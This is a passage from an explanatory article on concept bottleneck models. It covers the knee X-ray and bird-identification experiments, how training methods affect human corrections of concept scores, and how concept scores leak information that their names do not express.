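- no text: k ≤ 0
- English only: w₁ + k > 0
- French only: w₂ + k > 0
- both languages: w₁ + w₂ + k ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k > 0, and adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2k ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so more labels won't help. A linear classifier can fit any three of these pages, so the invalidation set has four members, the maximum for two features.

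The teacher can solve the problem by adding the sub-concept "bilingual page", which is 1 when A and B are both 1. The score A + B − 2(A and B) then gives the right answer every time:

| Page | A | B | A and B | A + B − 2(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| English only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both languages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear classifier can learn the sub-concept too, since A + B − 1.5 is above zero only when both languages are present. So the teacher can train "bilingual page" as an ordinary classifier and feed its output to the main classifier, without changing the algorithm.

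However, the source of the new score affects how many corrections an archivist has to make. Suppose the model wrongly detects French on an English-only page, so that A, B and the bilingual score are all 1 and the total is 0. An archivist corrects B to 0. If the model calculates the bilingual score from A and B, that score also drops to 0 and the total becomes 1, which is correct. If a separate detector scores "bilingual page" directly from the scan, that score stays at 1 and the total falls to −1, so the archivist has to notice and correct both scores.

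The other remedy is a more flexible label predictor. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images of one to four coloured shapes and gave two predictors perfect information about each shape. On an exclusive-or-style task with orange squares and blue circles, a linear predictor was right 76.6% of the time and a small neural network 95.3%. On picking out images with exactly one blue shape, they scored 67.7% and 98.2%. Turan and colleagues accept that the right composite concepts would let the linear predictor succeed, but argue that such concepts are harder to detect, become less interpretable as they get more specific, and rarely carry over to another task. "Bilingual page" is an easier case because people already use the phrase. Where no ordinary name exists, the network may be more practical, but its users can't check a prediction by hand as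 they could with a linear predictor's sum.

### When the model has two stages

Meek's analysis deals with a single classifier, but it extends fairly naturally to concept bottleneck models, because the concept predictor and the label predictor can each have any of the four faults. For the concept predictor in a knee model, the objects are X-rays and the target is whether, say, a bone spur is present. For the label predictor, the objects are lists of concept values, the target is the grade, and the list of concepts is the feature set F. As with the invented knee model, a developer can correct the concept scores to find out where to look first. If the answer stays wrong, the first place to look is the label predictor or its concept list. If the answer becomes right, it is the concept predictor.

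*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of tracing easier by using computer-generated pictures of robots. The robots belong to two invented types, Glorps and Drents, and the researchers know the rule that decides the type because they wrote it. In one experiment, the rule depended partly on whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, but the model's concept list contained only the six specific foot shapes that appeared in training. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of four new shapes. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the list can't show whether their feet are pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right about only 77% of them, compared with 92% of the rest. A model with the proper foot concept was right about 91% of the robots with new foot shapes and 93% of the rest. In Meek's terms, this is feature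 blindness in the second stage, and correcting the concept scores can't fix it.

The fault with knees was in the first stage, where the model's knee detector did no better than chance. The label predictor had learned a useful weight for knees, so corrections helped here. With the proper concept list, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the 88% of a network that predicted the type directly.

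A fault in one stage can hide a fault in the other. Skirzyński and colleagues barred the label predictor from giving knees a negative weight, as a developer with a plausible but mistaken belief about robots might do. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero, which left the label predictor too simple to represent the true rule. Before any concepts were corrected, the restricted model was still more accurate than the unrestricted one, because it ignored the knee detector, which did no better than chance. Correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which became the more accurate of the two. A developer who compared only the uncorrected models would have kept the restriction.

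Fixing the concept predictor can also require changing the label predictor. If radiologists correct some bone spur labels, retraining the concept predictor changes its scores, but the label predictor may have learned its weights from the old ones. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a procedure that updates the concept predictor first and then adjusts the label predictor to the new scores. The procedure estimates how the weights should change, which avoids retraining either predictor from scratch.

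Some errors can't be clearly traced to one stage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a mismatch that arises when developers train the label predictor on correct concept values but run it on predicted ones. A label predictor trained only on zeros and ones may give the wrong answer when it receives a 0.6 for a bone spur that is present. If replacing the 0.6 with 1 gives the right answer, that suggests a fault in the concept predictor, but a label predictor trained on predicted scores might have handled the 0.6 correctly. The developer could therefore repair this error in either stage.

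## Grading knee X-rays and naming birds through concepts

Training the label predictor on predicted concept scores helps it handle uncertain scores, but makes later corrections less useful. In a 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues measured this trade-off in models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify birds in photographs. They trained the models in three ways, then replaced wrong concept scores to see how much the answers improved.

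### The model and three ways to train it

Each training example has an input x, such as an X-ray, a list c of k concept values, and the correct answer y. The model consists of two functions, one inside the other:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g turns the input into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f turns those scores into the answer ŷ. The input can affect the answer only through the k scores, which is why they are called a "bottleneck". People have to supply concept values for the training examples, but g estimates the values for new inputs.

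Training uses two losses. L_Y measures how far the predicted answer is from the right one, and L_C does the same for a single concept. In the formulas below, i indexes the training examples and j indexes the concepts.

*Independent training* fits the two functions separately and gives f the recorded concept values:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)
- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

The label predictor learns to predict the answer from the recorded findings. In use, it receives g's estimates of those findings, and it has not been trained to handle their errors.

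*Sequential training* fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on its output:

- f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This lets the label predictor f compensate for weaknesses in the concept predictor g. If g's scores for a finding are mostly noise, f will give them little weight, even if radiologists consider the finding important.

*Joint training* adjusts both functions at once:

- f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

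The number λ sets how much concept errors count. Errors in the answer now change g as well, so a concept score can drift away from the recorded value if that improves the answer. This is one way a score can come to carry information that its name doesn't express. As λ approaches zero, joint training produces a standard network whose k middle values have no particular meaning. As λ grows very large, it becomes equivalent to sequential training.

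### Knee findings, recorded X-ray by X-ray

The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and contained 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. About 21,000 observations went into the training set and 11,000 into the test set, with no patient in both. The models had to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on joint space narrowing, bone spurs, and sclerosis (hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage). According to *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a disagreement of one grade can change a patient's treatment.

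Radiologists had also recorded 18 more specific findings. Koh and colleagues dropped those absent from at least 95% of the training data, because the models could not learn to predict them and including them made the grades less accurate. Of the ten concepts that remained, two describe the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, four describe bone spurs on the thigh bone and shin bone on each side, and four describe sclerosis in the same places.

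The archive recorded most of these findings only for people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier study and entered zeros. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Because the zeros were filled in based on grade and not on a reading of the X-ray, the concept labels for these people partly encode the grade the model is meant to predict. This doesn't affect joint space narrowing, which the archive recorded for everyone.

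### One list of attributes per bird species

The bird dataset, CUB, is a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one online worker who was not a bird expert marked 312 attributes as present or absent. These labels were noisy. For example, some workers called a belly red where others chose rufous, a reddish brown.

Koh and colleagues replaced the individual labels with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote. All photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 concept labels, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

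The vote removes many careless labels, but also real differences between birds. Males, females and young birds of one species may look different, and a photograph may not show the wings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the black tern. Most photographs show black underparts and a few show white, so the vote labels the underparts black in all of them. A model that correctly predicts white underparts for one of those few counts as wrong about the concept, and may then get the species wrong too.

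### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

For knees, Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the concept predictor and a small three-layer network as the label predictor. For birds, they used a larger image network, Inception-v3, followed by a weighted sum for each species. They compared these models with a standard network trained only on the answers. They also trained a *multitask* network, which learns to predict the concepts as a side task but doesn't use those predictions to reach its answer.

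The table gives the knee results as root-mean-square errors (the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values). Grade errors are in steps on the scale from 0 to 3. Concept errors are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The standard network's concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Knee concept error | Wrong bird attributes |
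|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On knees, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard one. The independent model's advantage of 0.006 means little, since its results varied by more than that between training runs. On birds, all three bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network. The joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, and the other two models' error rates were between 6 and 7 points higher.

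The multitask network is arguably the fairer comparison, because it learned from the same concept labels. It came close to the best concept models on the knee X-rays, which suggests that much of their advantage over the standard network came from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On birds it was the most accurate model, 3.7 points ahead of the joint model. However, it doesn't support interventions.

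The knee result also depended on having plenty of concept labels. Irfan and colleagues graded X-rays from the same archive using measurements of joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis. Agreement with the recorded grades was 0.63 from the measurements alone and 0.84 when the final stage also received the image, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had labels for the individual findings on only 400 to 500 images, and their bone spur grades had an average agreement of only 0.38. Koh and colleagues had concept values for the whole training set, though many were filled-in zeros. A bottleneck probably lowers accuracy only slightly when the first stage predicts its concepts well, and much more when it doesn't.

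### Probes and smaller training sets

The probes measure how much the standard network had learned about the concepts without being trained on them. On knees, the average correlation between predicted and recorded concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the concept models. On birds, the raw error rates are misleadingly low for both, because most species lack most attributes and a model can often be right by answering "absent". The F1 score, which doesn't count correct absences, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the concept models. Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn understandable features on its own. On knees, it did no better than the standard network. Developers who already know which concepts practitioners use do better to train a network on them than to rely on it to discover them.

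Concept labels can also reduce the number of training images a model needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model performed about as well as the standard network did with all of it. On birds, concept labels brought no comparable reduction. The joint and standard models performed best at every training-set size, and the joint model was slightly better than the standard one when data was scarce.

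Predicting through concepts required fewer knee X-rays but more labels. A quarter of the training set is about 5,300 observations, each labeled with ten concepts and a grade, which makes more than 58,000 values. The standard network needed about 21,000 grades. Koh and colleagues point out that this tradeoff can still be worthwhile in medicine, because obtaining another X-ray may mean another procedure for a patient, whereas a doctor already looking at the image can note several findings with little extra work.

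They also worked out a simple case in which the saving can be calculated. The input has d numbers, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Define a model's excess error as its average squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. With a large number n of training examples for each stage, the excess errors are roughly:

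- standard model: d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n
- independent concept model: at most (dσ_C² + kσ_Y²)/n

The standard model estimates d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise. The concept model estimates its d weights per concept from concept labels, which don't contain the answer's own noise. That noise affects only the k weights in the second stage.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10 concepts. If the answer's noise variance is 4 and the concepts' is 1, the standard model's excess error is 5,000/n and the concept model's is at most 1,040/n, about a fifth as much. If the variances are swapped, the concept model's figure rises to 4,010/n and most of the advantage disappears. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and cleanly labelled. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything the input can reveal about the answer, which real concept lists rarely do.

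### Correcting the scores for a knee

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on the knee models as follows:

1. On X-rays set aside for validation, they replaced one concept's predicted scores with the recorded values and measured how much the grades improved. They did this for each concept and ranked the ten by the improvement.
2. For each test X-ray, the model predicted all ten scores and computed a grade.
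3. They replaced the score of the top-ranked concept with its recorded value, left the other nine alone, and ran the label predictor again.
4. They replaced the second concept's score as well, recomputed the grade, and continued down the ranking until they had replaced all ten.

Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two with no corrections, but the best with all ten concepts corrected.

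To see why, suppose a bone spur should add exactly 1 to the severity score, and the concept predictor always outputs 0.7 when there is a spur and 0.3 when there isn't. An independently trained label predictor has learned from zeros and ones, so it uses a weight of 1 and adds only 0.7 for a knee with a spur. A sequentially trained one has learned from the 0.3s and 0.7s, so it uses the formula 2.5 × output − 0.75, which correctly gives 0 when there is no spur and 1 when there is.

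Now a radiologist confirms the spur and changes 0.7 to 1. The independent model adds 1, which is correct. The sequential model adds 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, so its previously correct answer becomes an overestimate even though the radiologist entered a true value. Its label predictor never learned the right output for a score of 1. A jointly trained model can have the same problem, and its concept scores may also have drifted from the recorded values.

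Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 instead of the usual 1, which gave concept errors very little weight. Its concept scores matched the recorded findings less well, and they drifted enough that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the prediction error.

Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a weighted sum left the models about as accurate without corrections, but they gained less from corrections. The paper calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. One possible reason, at least for the independent model, is that radiologists combine findings in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. Once all ten concepts are correct, any remaining error comes from the label predictor, but this limitation may have been hard to notice while the concept scores were noisy. Whatever the reason, a developer could not have predicted the difference from task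 accuracy and concept accuracy.

### Correcting the scores for a bird

Interventions on the bird models were more awkward because the sequential and joint label predictors take *logits* as input, even though each attribute is simply present or absent. Logits are unbounded numbers that a further formula would convert into probabilities. A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%, and a logit of 6 to more than 99%. No particular logit is the true value for "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that attribute's logits in the training data, and the 5th percentile for "absent". Developers still use this workaround, for example in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

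The choice of percentile is arbitrary, and Koh and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why independent training again gained most from corrections. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor received probabilities. Corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

They also corrected related attributes together, since a person looking at a wing would report its colour rather than answer a yes-or-no question about each possible colour. They chose the groups in random order, and it took several groups to produce a large gain, probably because many corrections were irrelevant to the bird in question.

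Shin and colleagues later showed how much the order of corrections matters. Correcting attributes one at a time in random order, they needed 43 corrections to halve the error on birds, but only 12 when they started with the attributes the model was least certain about, those with scores closest to 0.5. Independently trained models generally gained the most in their experiments too. On a set of skin disease photographs, corrections made the sequential and joint models worse, whichever order they used.

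Shin and colleagues also found a fault in how the bird experiments treated hidden parts. If a photograph didn't show the wings, the procedure set every wing attribute to "absent". They tried this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level. A black tern with its wings out of view still belongs to a species with black wings, so setting the black-wing attributes to "absent" shifts the label predictor towards another species.

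### Corrections from stored labels

In the 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections with a program that copied values from the dataset, so no radiologist or birdwatcher made them. Most of the stored knee values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say that showing this would need careful studies with people. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people made the corrections, and the concept values usually became more accurate but the final answers mostly did not.

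Using the stored labels as corrections gives the model an especially large advantage on birds. Every photograph of a species has the same list of 112 attributes, so a program that copies in the list nearly tells the model the species. When Shin and colleagues corrected all the attributes, the error fell to 0% on birds but remained at around 29% on the skin disease photographs. A birdwatcher could not reproduce the species list from one photograph, because they would sometimes see white underparts on a black tern or be unable to see its legs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic for this reason, and later work has raised wider doubts about what the bird scores measure.

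### Correcting some concepts but not others

A busy radiologist might check only two findings out of ten, and correcting only some of the errors can make a right answer wrong. The simplest case is when two errors cancel out. The invented knee model from earlier computes 2.0 × narrow joint space + 1.0 × bone spur − 1.5 and counts anything above zero as severe. Suppose a knee has a narrow joint space and no spur, and the model predicts 0.6 for narrow joint space and 0.5 for bone spur. The total is 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the model correctly grades the knee as severe. If a radiologist corrects only the spur score to 0, the total drops to −0.3 and the grade becomes wrong. Correcting the joint space score to 1 as well raises the total to 0.5, which makes the grade right again.

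Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often partial corrections do harm on the bird data. Their models had 50 attributes plus some unnamed values that also fed the label predictor. In one group of models, trained to do well once every attribute was correct, 91.2% of the random orders of correction at some point raised the average loss above its level with no corrections. This count includes minute increases, and the largest increase per model averaged only 0.005. Adding a training penalty for every correction that raised the loss reduced the share to 51.4%.

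A model can also avoid harmful corrections by hardly responding to any. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore split the effect of corrections into two parts:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in loss, counting only the corrections that raised it, and useful gain is the average decrease from the rest. A model that ignored the radiologist would have neither. In their own bird experiments, Lai and colleagues confirmed that the penalty reduced harm for all 80 sets of attributes, but the loss itself rose for all 80, almost entirely because the models were worse before anyone corrected them. On breast ultrasound images, they compared training for the worst possible corrections with training for average ones, giving both models the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm but reduced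 useful gain by more in all 21 comparisons. A developer who wants a model that responds well to corrections should therefore compare the loss after correction, not just count the corrections that make predictions worse.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from spurious correlations. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of place, so every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path. For the test they shuffled the places, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop. A model that had learned to identify cuckoos by the forest path would get them wrong.

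The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues say the concept models did better because species share concepts. "Black wings" appears in training against the backgrounds of all the black-winged species, so no single background predicts it well. Their choice of attributes helps, because each is present in at least 10 species, whereas an attribute unique to the cuckoo would have been as closely tied to the forest path as the cuckoo itself.

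The protection was only partial. The concept models still misidentified about half of the birds, and their attribute error rate was about 7%, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. For example, if one hospital scanner served the patients with the most advanced arthritis, narrow joint spaces, bone spurs and the final grade would all be associated with that scanner, and predicting through the findings might not help.

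Correcting concept scores can make up for an unfamiliar input if the label predictor receives only those scores. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary inputs with altered ones, such as photographs with random noise added. As they corrected more concepts, a plain concept bottleneck model reached the same accuracy on both, because the corrected scores replaced everything the noise could affect. Models that pass extra information to the label predictor did not recover fully, because that information still came from the noisy photograph.

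### A changed score is not a changed knee

Koh and colleagues' point about swelling applies to every concept in the knee model. If a radiologist sets the joint space score to normal and the predicted grade falls, that doesn't show that widening the joint space would treat the arthritis. Training rewards f for using any concept that predicts the grade, whether or not it causes the disease.

This is easy to overlook with the knee grade, because radiologists assign it partly by looking for the same findings that serve as concepts. If a surgeon removed a bone spur, a radiologist might well give the next X-ray a lower grade, but the cartilage would be no healthier. The model predicts what radiologists write down, so even a perfect account of how they reach a grade would not explain how the disease develops.

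Changing one score also creates a combination of scores that may not occur in patients. In a real knee, whatever restored the joint space might affect the bone spurs and sclerosis too, but in the 2020 models the other nine scores stay the same. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model whose concepts form a graph of causes and effects, so correcting one concept also updates the predictions for the concepts it influences. When the graph is right, such a model needs fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy. Whether its answers hold for a patient depends on the medical evidence for each link in the graph.

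## How concept scores carry information their names do not

Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept scores could make knee grade predictions slightly less accurate when training had given concept errors very little weight. Leakage can cause this, because a correction erases any extra information the score contained. Leakage can also mislead people who only read the scores, because a score of 0.7 for "black wing" may carry information that the label predictor uses but that has nothing to do with black wings.

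### Two species with black wings

Suppose a model classifies birds as crows or grackles using a single concept, "black wing". Both species have black wings, so the correct value is 1 for every bird and doesn't distinguish them. But the concept predictor gives crows about 0.9 and grackles about 0.7, perhaps because a grackle's glossy wings look blue in some photographs. A reader would interpret both scores as "probably black". The label predictor can learn to predict "crow" above 0.8 and "grackle" below it, and it will nearly always be right.

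A birdwatcher checks a photograph of a grackle that the model has identified correctly. The birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and raises the score for black wings from 0.7 to 1.0. The model answers "crow" when that score is above 0.8, so entering the true value makes its answer wrong.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.7 may simply reflect uncertainty about glossy wings, but joint training also encourages it. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct value. If the two species are equally common, lowering the grackles' score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the average concept loss by about 0.13. The loss on the species prediction falls from 0.69, the value for a pure guess between two species, to almost zero. If concept errors counted ten times as much, this gap would raise the total loss, but a narrower gap adds less concept loss, and a label predictor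 with large enough weights can separate 0.90 from 0.89.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe the same effect with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but a classifier might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

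### Odd and even digits without fours or fives

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. The correct concept values were therefore 0 for every picture, and a model that used only these values could do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy. The researchers used sequential training, so the odd-or-even task had no influence on the concept predictor, but the model was still right 69% of the time.

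The scores were useful because each depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between, say, "4" and "not 4". A 9 might look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher "is a 4" score. That score had a −0.72 correlation with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and position along that direction was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

A concept score that predicts well is weak evidence that the concept itself matters. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a model's estimate of "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data.

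They also tested a concept list that lacked something the answer depends on. Their artificial data contained three independent quantities, and the answer was yes if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of only the first two. Those signs settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third quantity. A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached 75% accuracy, the highest those values allow.

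Jointly trained models with the same two concepts exceeded 90% when concept errors had low weight. Either concept score alone could predict the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information. The researchers then added an unnamed value to the model, hoping it would represent the missing concept instead. It did not do so consistently, and the two named scores still predicted the missing sign with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

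### Rounding the scores

The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it, so that crows and grackles both get a 1 for a concept they share. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. Models that used unrounded scores were still highly accurate, but rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model that used yes-or-no scores and was trained on shuffled concept labels stayed at or near chance.

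However, many yes-or-no answers together can carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated the side on which a picture fell as a concept. These concepts had no nameable meaning. The table gives the average accuracy on odd and even digits.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
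| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each answer narrows down where the picture lies among the digits. Shuffled labels may make rounding look more effective than it is, because they no longer match anything in the pictures, so a concept predictor has nothing to learn from them. Rounding also can't remove information that is already in the labels. With the species-wide bird labels, even a yes-or-no list can identify the species, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

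Rounding usually lowers accuracy as well. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that early advice was to use yes-or-no concepts and train the two stages separately, but this lowered performance because the stages could not adapt to each other. Havasi and colleagues attributed the drop to two limitations and proposed a remedy for each.

The usual concept predictor estimates each concept separately. If an animal's skin is hard to make out, it may give "fur" and "scales" 0.5 each. Treated as independent, those scores imply a one-in-four chance that the animal has both, which is impossible. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts in sequence, using the earlier predictions to make each new one, so predicting fur makes scales very unlikely.

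The concept list can also be incomplete. To address this, researchers added a *side-channel*, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns on its own. Users can switch it off when they need an answer based only on the named concepts. The researchers also defined a completeness score, the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. A low score means that important concepts are missing.

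They tested the sequential predictor on the bird data with all 112 concepts and no side-channel. λ is again the weight on concept errors. In the middle column, a photograph counts as correct only if the model got every concept right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
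| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 named the species correctly for 82.1% of the photographs but got the full concept list right for almost none. Corrections quickly made the joint models worse but improved both yes-or-no models.

The comparison somewhat favours the yes-or-no models, because their label predictor was a small neural network, while the joint models used only a weighted sum. The 81.4% also needs careful interpretation, because a predictor that uses its earlier answers to make later ones can settle on one species' list of concepts.

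The gains were smaller on hospital records from 17,289 patients, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The sequential model predicted a patient's early warning score correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the best joint model, but each of its passes through the training data took about seven times as long. When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts, the yes-or-no models with the side-channel performed as well as the joint ones, and corrections still worked.

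### Two kinds of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) defines separate scores for leakage about the answer and leakage about other concepts. Both scores use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options.

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the conditions for the two kinds:

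- concepts-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j is a different concept

A concept's score has concepts-task leakage if it contains more information about the answer than the concept's true value does, and interconcept leakage if it contains more information about another concept than that true value does.

The true value of "black wing" is 1 for every crow and grackle, so it gives no information about the species. The score separates the two completely, so it contains one bit about the species when it should contain none. Suppose the model also has the concept "yellow eye", which is true of adult grackles and false of crows. The wing score then also contains one bit about eye colour, so the same gap between 0.9 and 0.7 counts as both kinds of leakage.

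These inequalities compare totals, so they can miss some leakage. A poor wing detector might lose half a bit of legitimate information about the species and gain half a bit from the photo's background, and the two would cancel out. Mutual information is also hard to calculate for continuous scores, so researchers have to estimate it.

Even so, Parisini and colleagues report that their two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. A developer could use them to reject a model before asking experts for corrections. They also identify the main causes of leakage and offer guidelines for avoiding it. The experiments by Mahinpei and Havasi already point to several causes: missing concepts, too little weight on concept errors, and concept predictors that ignore relationships between concepts. A developer can address these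 by extending the concept list, raising λ, or predicting the concepts in sequence.

### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went in the opposite direction and gave each concept more room. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For every input, the network computes a vector v⁺ to use if the concept is present, a vector v⁻ to use if it is absent, and a probability p that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

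v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

Users see only p. If the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.1 but a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, the birdwatcher sets p to 1. This replaces the mixture, which was nine-tenths v⁻, with v⁺. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

Suppose v⁺ for "black wing" is (1, 0.5) when the photograph shows a crow and (1, −0.5) when it shows a grackle. The first number represents black wings, and the second distinguishes the species. Setting p to 1 for both birds doesn't change the second number, so the label predictor can still tell them apart, whereas the same correction to a single score erased the difference.

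The extra room in the vectors raises accuracy most when the concept list is too short. In one of the 2022 tests, a model had to sort photographs of faces into 256 categories using six concepts. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 possible combinations, too few to separate 256 categories, but vectors computed from the photograph can separate them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that, across their tests, their models matched or beat standard networks in task accuracy and gained more from corrections than ordinary concept bottleneck models did.

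The displayed probabilities now explain less of the answer. The screen may show "black wing: 1.0" for both the crow and the grackle, and nothing that explains why the predictions differ. A model with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per concept, a size used in later experiments, passes 1,792 numbers to its label predictor but displays only 112. Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores were not enough to reconstruct such a model's bird predictions. Parisini and colleagues found interconcept leakage in these models, in addition to the leakage about the answer that the design deliberately allows.

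### Should a model leak?

The case against leakage is strongest when people rely on the scores to understand a decision. Havasi and colleagues argue that a supervisor can never be sure whether a high score for "fur" means the model found fur or reflects something else about the animal. To understand why a small change in "fur" turns a cat into a dog, the supervisor would need to know how that particular concept predictor behaves, which the names were supposed to make unnecessary.

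Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that some of it is necessary, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. As Knab and colleagues note in their survey, the missing information must either be lost at the bottleneck or leak through it. If it is lost, the model is less accurate and its concepts still can't fully account for the right answer.

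To show how limiting leakage can reduce accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as good. Correcting those scores improved its accuracy further, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the first model with all 22 concepts corrected.

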